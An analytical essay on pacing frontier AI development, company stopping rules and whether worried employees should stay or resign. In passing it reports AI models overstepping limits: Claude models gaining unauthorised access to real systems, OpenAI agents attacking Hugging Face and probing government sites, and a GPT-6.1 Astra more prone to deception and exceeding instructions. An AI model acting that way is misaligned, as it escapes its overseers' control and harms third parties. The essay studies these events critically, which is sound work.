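Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By his figures, American companies could slow down by several months and keep some of their lead, but the extra year or two he hopes for would probably use up all of it. They might be able to delay somewhat longer, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and could slow down too if those models improved more slowly.

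A longer slowdown would require China's cooperation. He thinks a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest agreement to reach, joint standards for testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be hardest. He argues that each country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but preserved each side's deterrent.

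The comparison with Cold War arms control is encouraging about whether rivals would want to slow down together, but less encouraging about whether they could verify each other's compliance. Satellites let the Americans and Soviets count each other's missile silos, but they can't show how much of a laboratory's research a model is doing. A small lead in recursive self-improvement might also grow by itself, unlike a small lead in missiles.

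Amodei also wants the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. This would preserve the American lead, allowing more time for safety, but it gives China a reason to suspect that pacing is meant to keep it behind. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the idea a "Cold War tactic". A promise by American companies to slow down first would ease some of that suspicion. The two governments have at least set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help them build trust before they attempt anything as ambitious as a limit on the pace of AI development.

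### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya read Amodei's September essay as a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating "enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

The leaders could profit from a joint slowdown. Training frontier models is expensive, and companies that agreed to train fewer could save money while customers kept paying for existing ones. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. A share price can move for many reasons on a single day, but investors evidently did not expect the delay to ruin the company.

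A slowdown that bound only the leading companies, however, would not protect their lead for long, because others could catch up. It would protect their lead if it also held back smaller competitors, for example by requiring tests that only a large company could afford. But a slowdown that let competitors pass the leaders and build the same dangerous systems would do little for safety. Any effective agreement therefore has to bind companies that had no part in making it, which is a strong argument for having a public authority set the limits.

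The limits could apply to any model above a set capability level, whoever built it, and leave start-ups free to compete below that level. Felstead wants any legal protection to be narrow, with conditions that keep companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. Companies could discuss dangerous capabilities and when to pause, for instance, but not prices or customers. A company that asks for an exemption mainly because it fears catastrophe would lose little by accepting those terms.

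## What would building it carefully require?

No American law yet limits how fast a frontier developer can advance, and the leading companies have not agreed on a common limit. A developer that continues still has to decide how to build the technology. Amodei writes in his November essay that he began with the "haunting question" of whether to work in AI at all. He came to think that how people build it matters too, because their choices largely determine how large the risk is.

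His argument starts with what a developer can do about its own models. It can train them carefully to keep them under control, test them, and add safeguards that make them harder to misuse. People can also use carefully built AI to defend themselves against carelessly built AI. If other companies copy these practices, the world ends up safer than it would have been without the careful developer.

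Care clearly makes some difference. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment at another company, which is a mistake competent engineers can prevent. But *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) also attributes the incidents to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Good engineering practice is less likely to fix these because, as Marks says, developers cannot yet robustly align a model.

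Amodei's conclusion that the right choices can make the risks "very small" is much harder to accept. Better choices would have to remove 96% of the risk to bring his own estimate of 25% down to 1%. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that operational excellence and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence.

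The forecaster Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that reducing the risks to a very low level would require many years of slowdown, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system. If he is right, the most careful company in the race could do everything Amodei recommends and still be far too dangerous.

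### The race to the top

Amodei relies on other companies to copy Anthropic, and he expects this to happen in several ways. They can use the safety methods it publishes. They may also adopt a practice because it is helping Anthropic win recruits from them, and customers and journalists sometimes press them to adopt one. Once several companies follow a practice, lawmakers can more easily require it. Anthropic also publishes detailed analyses of risk, which Amodei thinks help the public oversee the industry.

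He concedes "a real tension" in this strategy. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz emphasizes this point because it suggests that Anthropic could have much of its good influence from second place. He thinks Anthropic is drawing its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and that this isn't worthwhile if the "top" is still inadequate.

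There is some evidence that safety policies spread. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which called for stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to define which risks they would consider intolerable.

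But companies can also become less cautious in response to each other. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its pledge to pause. Companies copied each other's frameworks quickly, but a framework is easy to keep until it stops a company from doing something it wants to do.

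To show that the race to the top works, Anthropic would need evidence that rivals adopted a practice because of its example and kept to it once it became expensive. It would also have to show that the safety gained outweighs the harm from speeding up AI development. Amodei's stories about recruits are weak evidence, partly because, as Mowshowitz suspects, candidates may say what they think Anthropic wants to hear. A better test would compare practices that Anthropic pioneered with similar ones that outside experts recommended but no leading company had tried. If Anthropic's practices spread much faster, its example probably mattered.

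Accidents can also make companies more careful. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and that Anthropic disclosed a similar pause afterwards. Both companies had just had incidents of their own, so neither pause shows much about whether one company's caution leads others to be careful.

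### Five principles for a law

Amodei does not think good examples are enough. Even if most companies operate safely, he writes, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he wants a law to require. Anthropic has already taken some steps in the same direction:

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does voluntarily |
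| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | An assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, and a government power to block training, internal use or release | Has delayed some releases and limited the internal use of one model |
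| Embedded evaluators | Access much like an employee's at every frontier company | Has admitted METR, SecureBio and Accenture |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve its successors | Waits 14 days, as an experiment |
| Pacing the frontier | Limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | Has delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks |

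Some of these steps cost Anthropic money. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), it held back new models because the filters that detect misuse were not yet good enough. The company also says the pretraining delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, The Straits Times, 2026).

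Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also says obeying it should not protect a company from liability. This position is stronger than the one in an Anthropic draft bill that leaked earlier in the autumn. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought that bill was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

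The waiting period would probably help less than it first appears. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in a forecasting model built by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

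Häggström made the simpler assumption that all progress stops during each wait, which implied that a wait of 60 to 90 days would buy at least a year. Gould and Bostock's result contradicts that estimate. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, the waiting period would have to last almost six months to gain the first of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for. Using the same forecasting model, Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since Anthropic's other research continues, though he suspects that this is slightly too low. These forecasts are very uncertain, but they suggest that delaying one stage of training gains little time while AI keeps speeding up the rest of the work.

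Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how a government should set the pace. Amodei is open to limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, but prefers to block models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities, because this rewards companies for making their models safer. He suggests that a federal AI standards centre could decide when to block a model. Lifland prefers limits on computing power because they don't require anyone to judge whether a particular model is safe. Such judgements will be contested while the science of risk assessment is immature. He still wants the government to have the power to block models, since he trusts companies even less than he trusts the government to weigh the risks of their work.

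### A promise to stop

Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely and says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promises much less than it seems to, because it applies only if Anthropic decides that AI *cannot* be built safely. The more likely danger is that people could eventually build it safely but don't yet know how. Anthropic can agree with Hubinger that it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and carry on without breaking Amodei's promise. Under a stricter promise, Anthropic would not train its next model until it had shown that it could keep that model under control.

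The promise also depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and they have strong reasons to go on believing that safe AI is possible. A rule for stopping is more credible if it passes four tests:

- Outsiders can observe the trigger, such as a test score or an accident.
- The rule names who decides, and that person does not profit from continuing.
- The company accepts a definite cost in advance, so that it can't later say stopping would be too expensive.
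- Someone outside the company can check that it has stopped.

Amodei's promise fails all four. Some other promises do better, as do some decisions that companies made in 2026 without having promised anything:

| Promise or decision | Observable trigger | Independent decision maker | Cost accepted in advance | Outside verification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Partly | No | Yes | No |
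| Google DeepMind's framework, 2024–25 | Yes | No | Partly | Not required |
| Anthropic's policy before February 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Partly | No | In narrow circumstances | Partly |
| Training pauses after incidents, 2026 | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Partly | No | No | No |

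In every case the company decides for itself. Anthropic comes closest to having an independent body that could decide instead. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and trustees may not directly hold company stock, according to Fortune's October 2026 report on Anthropic's share structure. But the trust chooses directors and does not approve training runs, and the founders' holding company has 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

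OpenAI's charter promises the most demanding kind of stop, since OpenAI would have to give up the race and help a careful rival that was close to winning it. The charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years. Nobody can observe that chance directly, however, and OpenAI would decide whether the rival was careful enough to deserve help. It is also unclear how the promise applies when several companies are level, as they were in late 2026, because each can say that no rival is ahead.

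Google DeepMind's framework has a clearer trigger. The company tests its models for signs that they are approaching certain dangerous capabilities, such as providing major help with cyberattacks. Under the first version, the company would pause development or deployment, or adopt additional protocols, if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready. The option to adopt additional protocols leaves a lot of room to continue. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

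### Did Anthropic break its word?

Anthropic's original policy came closest to a real stopping rule. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the 2023 policy as quoted by PC Gamer. Under these rules, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons.

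On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment to pause. The new version of its policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and introduced regular risk reports, with outside review of some. Time reported that Anthropic still promised a delay if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. No law prevented the change. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and uses a separate document to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI safety.

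Anthropic (2026) presented the changes in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy as the result of what it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years. A critical essay, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some of them now consider safety promises from any AI lab worthless. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay defending the revision, argues that the original policy could achieve much of its purpose without "ironclad" commitments. If enough companies adopted a safety measure, or agreed that it was important, governments could more easily require it.

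Rules should change as people learn more. Nobody in 2023 knew which tests would be informative in 2026, and a company that could never revise its policy would end up following bad rules or promising very little. But according to Firstpost, Anthropic also attributed its policy change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Heightened competition is not new knowledge about AI safety, and a promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when rivals are pressing ahead.

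Anthropic's better defence is that pausing alone might achieve little if less careful companies carried on. But that was also true in 2023, and Anthropic could have made its promise conditional from the start. Critics are right that it withdrew a commitment just as keeping it was becoming expensive. It did so openly, and since February it has published four further versions with marked-up copies showing each change (Anthropic, 2026).

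A company can keep the freedom to revise its rules without being able to escape them when they become inconvenient. The US Constitution lets members of Congress raise their own pay, but the raise cannot take effect until after the next election. A developer could likewise apply any loosening of its safety policy only to models it has not yet begun to train, and only after outsiders have reviewed the change. This rule would have prevented Anthropic from narrowing its security standard in May 2025, about a week before the standard first applied to one of its models. The change excluded some threats from employees with privileged access.

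### Stopping in practice

The pauses of 2026 show that developers can interrupt their work. Before the summer, Anthropic had argued that it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules. After the July incidents, it stopped using some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual work. Having criteria for ending the emergency improved on the flu researchers' pause of 2012, although Anthropic itself judged whether its teams had met them.

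OpenAI's conditions were vaguer. In September it halted training for the second time in three months, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted unexpectedly while searching US government websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). An outsider could not tell from that statement what safeguards OpenAI needed or how it would know they worked.

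Pauses like these depend on an accident serious enough to notice but small enough to survive. For the danger Hubinger fears most, the first clear accident might come too late, so a developer needs triggers that would start a pause earlier.

In April 2026, without waiting for an accident, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at hacking. Those organisations used it to secure their software. An outside review by Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, so Anthropic's concern had some basis. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

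This was a sensible way to reduce misuse, but it would do much less to prevent a loss of control. Criminals can't use a model that the company keeps to itself, but recursive self-improvement can happen entirely inside the company. Anthropic's waiting period and its limits on internal use are aimed more directly at that danger.

OpenAI gave up more when it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), the model was more prone to deception than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. OpenAI confirmed the decision a day before its annual developer conference, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson doubts the cancellation was a publicity stunt, partly because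 investors were already reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

OpenAI had cancelled a product but not the research behind it, since it planned to use the same underlying model for later versions of GPT-6. Jackson thinks the company made the right call, but that it is "negligent and naive" to let any private company make it, since the next company may face stronger financial pressure. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. If OpenAI had published its bar in advance, outsiders could have checked whether Astra met it.

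## Should a worried employee stay, object or leave?

One engineer who resigns slows a company far less than a pause in training would, but the effect can still be large in absolute terms. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company adds one percentage point to the risk of human extinction by speeding up the race, and that its 2,000 technical staff contribute equally. One percentage point is about 82 million expected deaths, or 41,000 per employee. Even if a replacement would do 90% of the same work, the engineer's resignation would prevent about 4,100 expected deaths. A safety researcher at the same company might prevent as many by working there, so an employee's role can matter more than the choice of employer.

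In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it by complaining (voice). He argued that loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives their complaints time to work. Employees can use either option or both. Marks stayed at Anthropic and warned the public, Coxon left and warned the public, and Rotblat left the bomb project under orders not to say why.

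Hirschman saw that the people who care most about quality often leave an organisation first, depriving it of its best critics. He also saw that nobody can fully leave an organisation whose harm reaches everyone. A researcher who quits Anthropic, for example, faces the same danger from superintelligence as before. Hirschman therefore thought it could be useful for sensible officials to stay in a government on a dangerous course, so that some would be there when a crisis came. But he knew that officials who stay can become tame dissenters, whose objections everyone expects and nobody acts on, as happened to some in Lyndon Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War.

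虎嗅网's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026) recounts in Chinese New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. It reports similar complaints from former AI researchers that leaders listened carefully and promised changes but did not make them.

### Why Carlsmith joined Anthropic

Carlsmith joined Anthropic even though he puts the probability of catastrophe in the double digits. He thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of playing an important role in one, and that everyone who works there should face this directly. He joined because he thought helping to design Claude's character might be the most useful thing he could do. He also wanted to see how frontier AI development works in practice, after years of writing about it from a distance.

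One objection is that a better description of Claude's character may hardly matter, because it is easy to write an instruction not to take over the world, and most of the danger probably comes from models that disobey their instructions. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this argument but still thinks the work is worth trying.

A broader objection is that nobody should work for a company that makes the world more dangerous. He accepts that a typical employee of a harmful company does harm by strengthening whatever the company is doing, but particular work can have the opposite effect. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. Even if he changed his mind, he would not necessarily leave, provided his own work still helped. He thinks Hubinger, for example, is right to work there.

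Carlsmith has a weaker answer to the worry that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care about safety. When so many of them work in one place, they may come to think alike and hesitate to criticise their employer, and governments and nonprofits lose people they need. He agrees that this is a real downside and says he is mostly just accepting it.

He tried to protect his freedom to speak before he joined Anthropic. The company has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can otherwise write freely about AI if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He says he would treat losing that freedom in practice as a strong reason to leave. These precautions are better than trusting the company's culture, though informal pressure could still make him more cautious.

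Carlsmith's decision to accept equity is harder to defend. A critic asked why someone with influence over safety would accept shares that could lose much of their value if he concluded that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real, but that he also cared about his family, how much he could donate, and his freedom to choose later work. He planned to accept the equity for now, manage his finances so that he could afford to lose the shares, and reconsider as he learned more about the job.

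Researchers who can afford to lose money can still be tempted to protect it. If a researcher owns $4 million of shares and a long delay would cut their value by a quarter, recommending the delay means recommending a personal loss of $1 million. Giving the shares to charity helps, but a donor who expects the money to save lives may also want the price to rise. One of Carlsmith's new colleagues thought that friendships and a secure, respected job biased them far more than their shares did. That may be true, though an employee can more easily give up shares than friendships.

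### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September 2026. Nolan dates his announcement to Monday, but TNW dates it to Tuesday. Revkin (2026) reprinted the post in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* late on Tuesday, American time, and said Coxon had written it that evening.

Coxon was 27 and had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly and so were racing to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He believed people should be extraordinarily confident that no better path exists before they try to solve alignment at top speed.

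*The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reports that Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, was surprised that Coxon could be so sure after six weeks in the job. 虎嗅网 reports that Coxon had joined Anthropic in May, about four months earlier. Either way, that was a short time to judge the company's culture. But Coxon had worked on frontier models since 2023, and his main argument does not depend on inside knowledge of Anthropic.

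Coxon's resignation is easier to defend than a safety researcher's would be, because he worked on capabilities, and anyone who thinks they are advancing too fast has a simple reason to stop advancing them. He didn't tell everyone else to quit, but he asked researchers whether they should keep working quietly because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions. He was optimistic that American companies could agree to slow down, but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models.

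### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson left OpenAI about a month later, after three and a half years, and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese retelling of his essay.

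Robinson objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response. He wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Those failures grow as the systems become more capable. In an example of his reported by 华尔街见闻, a monitoring system raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and staff stopped the training run by hand two and a half hours later.

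A safety staffer who quit OpenAI wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants, with enough layers of backup that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). He could not recall meeting a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or reactors from melting down. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring.

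Employees who stay could act on Robinson's complaint by demanding that OpenAI hire engineers from aviation and nuclear power. But he thought staff were too busy rushing from one launch to the next to consider major changes, so the pressure would have to come from outside. His own experience is good evidence for this, because he had one of the best positions in the company for raising such objections and concluded that they weren't enough.

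### Bengio's call to leave

Bengio went further in an open letter on 8 October, telling researchers he had trained, and those who had learned from his work, to leave frontier companies if they truly prioritise safety. He wrote that he was not judging people who stay, and he admitted that they have more information and resources than outsiders. But he thinks the companies' safety work does too little to slow the race, partly because it can conflict with making the next model easier to ship.

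The letter is also a recruitment appeal. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build AI that will not scheme against people. He says that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, but that it and similar groups still lack time and people. That sum is about one ten-thousandth of the $2 trillion valuation Anthropic was seeking. A researcher who moves to LawZero gains independence but gives up a lot of access, and frontier companies might not adopt what LawZero invents.

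Keeping access is a weaker reason to stay now that METR's evaluators work inside Anthropic. A researcher who mainly wants to know what the company is doing could apply to work for an evaluator and hold no shares in the company.

Some worried people have published reasons for staying, such as Marks's hope that safety research at Anthropic will help. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, was less certain. Hours before Coxon's announcement, he wrote that he was wondering for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Coxon says that others stay out of a kind of fatalism, but fatalism doesn't justify staying.

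### Which jobs are worth taking?

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, sums up its recommendation as "it's complicated". Its *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) favours jobs aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk, such as alignment research, some governance work, designing rules for releasing models safely, and protecting models from theft. The nonprofit thinks such work can be valuable even at a company that is making the world more dangerous overall.

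It recommends avoiding most other jobs unless the applicant has great confidence in the company's leaders. These include sales, marketing, fundraising and operations as well as capability research, because they all help the company advance faster. I find this persuasive, since even salespeople who never work on a model bring in revenue that pays for the next one.

80,000 Hours also rejects the excuse that another applicant would do the same harm. A company usually offers the job to the person it expects to do it best, so the runner-up would probably have done less harm. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that talent is scarce.

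Part of this advice looks dated. The nonprofit last revised it substantially in August 2024, when it thought work after pretraining was less likely to speed up progress towards transformative AI. The next month OpenAI released o1, which got much of its ability from reinforcement learning after pretraining. An engineer who does that kind of work today should probably count it as capability work.

80,000 Hours discloses a conflict of interest. Holden Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours is also part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. 80,000 Hours calls many jobs at these companies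 harmful, so it isn't simply promoting them, but applicants should also ask people without such ties.

### Does safety work mainly help safety?

Some critics advise against taking even safety jobs at AI companies. They argue that companies use almost any method of understanding or controlling a model, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, to build a better product. Engineers can try to raise a model's score on a test for dangerous abilities, and research into how models work internally could reveal ways to train them more efficiently. The critics also think a safety team makes continued scaling look responsible when nobody has solved the main safety problem.

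This objection is right that safety research can do harm, but whether it does depends on how much sooner it makes superintelligence arrive. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and an extra year of safety research would remove a tenth of it, or two percentage points. Each day of delay then reduces the risk by about 0.0055 points. A new alignment method that cuts the risk by 0.1 points does more good than harm if it brings superintelligence forward by less than about 18 days.

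Nobody can measure either number well, but researchers can ask whether the company would fund the work if it did nothing for sales. If a method makes models more pleasant to use, the company would probably develop it without worried employees, so a worried employee adds little by working on it. Work on protecting models from theft or investigating accidents is more likely to be neglected if nobody inside the company insists on it. Research also does more for safety if the company lets employees publish it, because other developers can then use it.

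A safety team can help the public by informing it and harm it by reassuring it, and the size of each effect is hard to judge. Robinson's 12 reports gave outsiders information they would otherwise have lacked, but the reports also accompanied launches he came to think were rushed. An employee in that position could insist on stating plainly in each report what the tests could not rule out, and treat a manager's refusal as a reason to leave.

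### What happens when worried people leave?

Suppose that 40 people on a team of 100 are seriously worried about catastrophe. Half of them resign, and the company replaces them with 20 people, four of whom are worried. The team now has 24 worried people instead of 40. If it makes decisions by majority, the change may not matter, since the worried people were already outvoted. The change matters much more if one of the people who left could have blocked a launch.

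OpenAI's history fits this pattern but does not prove it. Anthropic's founders were among the first to leave. In the spring of 2024, several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling superintelligence, resigned over a lack of support. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI had reportedly not given the team the 20% of its computing power that it had publicly promised, and it dissolved the team after they left. But cautious people would also leave a company that was already becoming less cautious, and even after these departures, OpenAI paused training and cancelled a release in 2026.

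People who leave can also return with more power. Paul Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI and left in 2021. According to 华尔街见闻, he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation on 9 September 2026, along with its safety and security committee, which has the final say on safety decisions. Others gained influence elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* cites Jade Leung, who went from OpenAI to become chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project.

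### What have protests changed?

Staff at AI companies have been protesting for years, with mixed results:

| Protest | What followed | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google, 2018: thousands signed a letter against a military AI contract, and about a dozen resigned | Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons | Google dropped the promise in 2025 |
| OpenAI, 2023: more than 700 of about 770 staff threatened to leave after the board fired Altman | Altman returned within days, and most of the board left | Staff used their power to restore a chief executive, not to improve safety |
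| OpenAI, May 2024: former staff exposed agreements not to criticise the company | OpenAI stopped using them | It changed the rules for leavers, not how it built AI |
| "Right to Warn" letter, June 2024: 13 current and former staff asked for anonymous reporting and freedom to criticise | California required anonymous reporting channels in 2025 | The letter may not have caused this |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026: more than 1,300 staff asked for tools to slow AI development | Heads of leading companies endorsed pacing within two months | No common limit yet |

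Employees who protested did best when they asked for something specific that the company could grant quickly, or when almost all of them threatened to leave together. Nobody has yet used either method to stop a frontier training run. 80,000 Hours says OpenAI employees' concerns about the company's political activities led to meaningful clarifications and commitments. These were also fairly easy concessions for the company to make.

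Coxon's post got about 169 million views, reaching far more people than most protests do. Amodei called for a slowdown four days later, but he gave other reasons, and Clark's post shows that senior people were already worried. Coxon can probably claim at most that he made it easier for others to speak. Hubinger's reply may have done as much as the resignation to get the public's attention, so an employee who stays can strengthen the protest of one who leaves.

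The OpenAI revolt of 2023 suggests an option that worried staff have not tried. They could promise to resign if, say, 300 colleagues made the same promise and the company then trained a model that had failed the company's safety tests. Nobody would have to leave alone, and the company would know in advance what it stood to lose. Staff would have to mean it, though, because a bluff would make the next threat useless.

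### What can an employee safely say?

Confidentiality agreements generally stop staff from publishing technical details or internal documents, but not from giving their opinions. OpenAI parted with three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information, shortly before Robinson's departure became public. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the two events. Outsiders cannot tell whether the three were careless or trying to warn someone, but their colleagues will probably be more cautious either way.

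Companies can also use money to keep departing employees quiet. Before May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or admitting that the agreements existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, expecting to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. 虎嗅网 says companies may still tie leavers' vested shares to such agreements, but the people in its article left in different years, so it may be describing older cases. Anyone planning to resign should check their own contract.

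The law protects only some disclosures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. Employees must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and may report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

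These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify. They don't cover posts on X or interviews with journalists. A broken monitoring system might count as a specific danger, but a general belief that the AI race has a 10% chance of killing everyone may not.

An older California law protects employees much more widely, but only when they report something they reasonably believe is illegal, and building superintelligence is not illegal. In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, the law protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is "likely" to be endangered. British tribunals have read "likely" as more probable than not, so even Amodei's 25% would be too low.

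The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed American companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. It now covers Anthropic's staff, because the company has sold shares to the public. A researcher who thinks Anthropic has misled investors about its safety tests could therefore use it. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect AI workers who report dangers as well as crimes. Anyone thinking of making a disclosure should see an independent lawyer first, since the company's lawyers represent the company rather than its employees.

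### Questions to answer in advance

An employee can decide more clearly before a crisis, when no bonus, launch date or loyal team depends on the answer. It helps to write the answers down, date them and give a copy to someone who does not work in the industry:

- What does your work change that a replacement's would not, and does it mainly make models safer or more powerful?
- What event would make you leave? It should be something you could recognise on the day, such as the company weakening a safety rule just before the rule would have delayed a model, or a manager removing a warning from your report.
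- If you stay in order to object, what do you want the company to do, and by what date?
- Who can actually grant it, and have you asked them?
- How much money would you lose by leaving next month, and could you live with that?
- If your manager moved you from safety work to capability work, would you refuse?
- Who would tell you honestly that you had started making excuses?
- What could you do elsewhere, and have you spoken to anyone who does it?
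- What would you say publicly on leaving, and does anything you have signed forbid it?
- What would the company have to change for you to come back?

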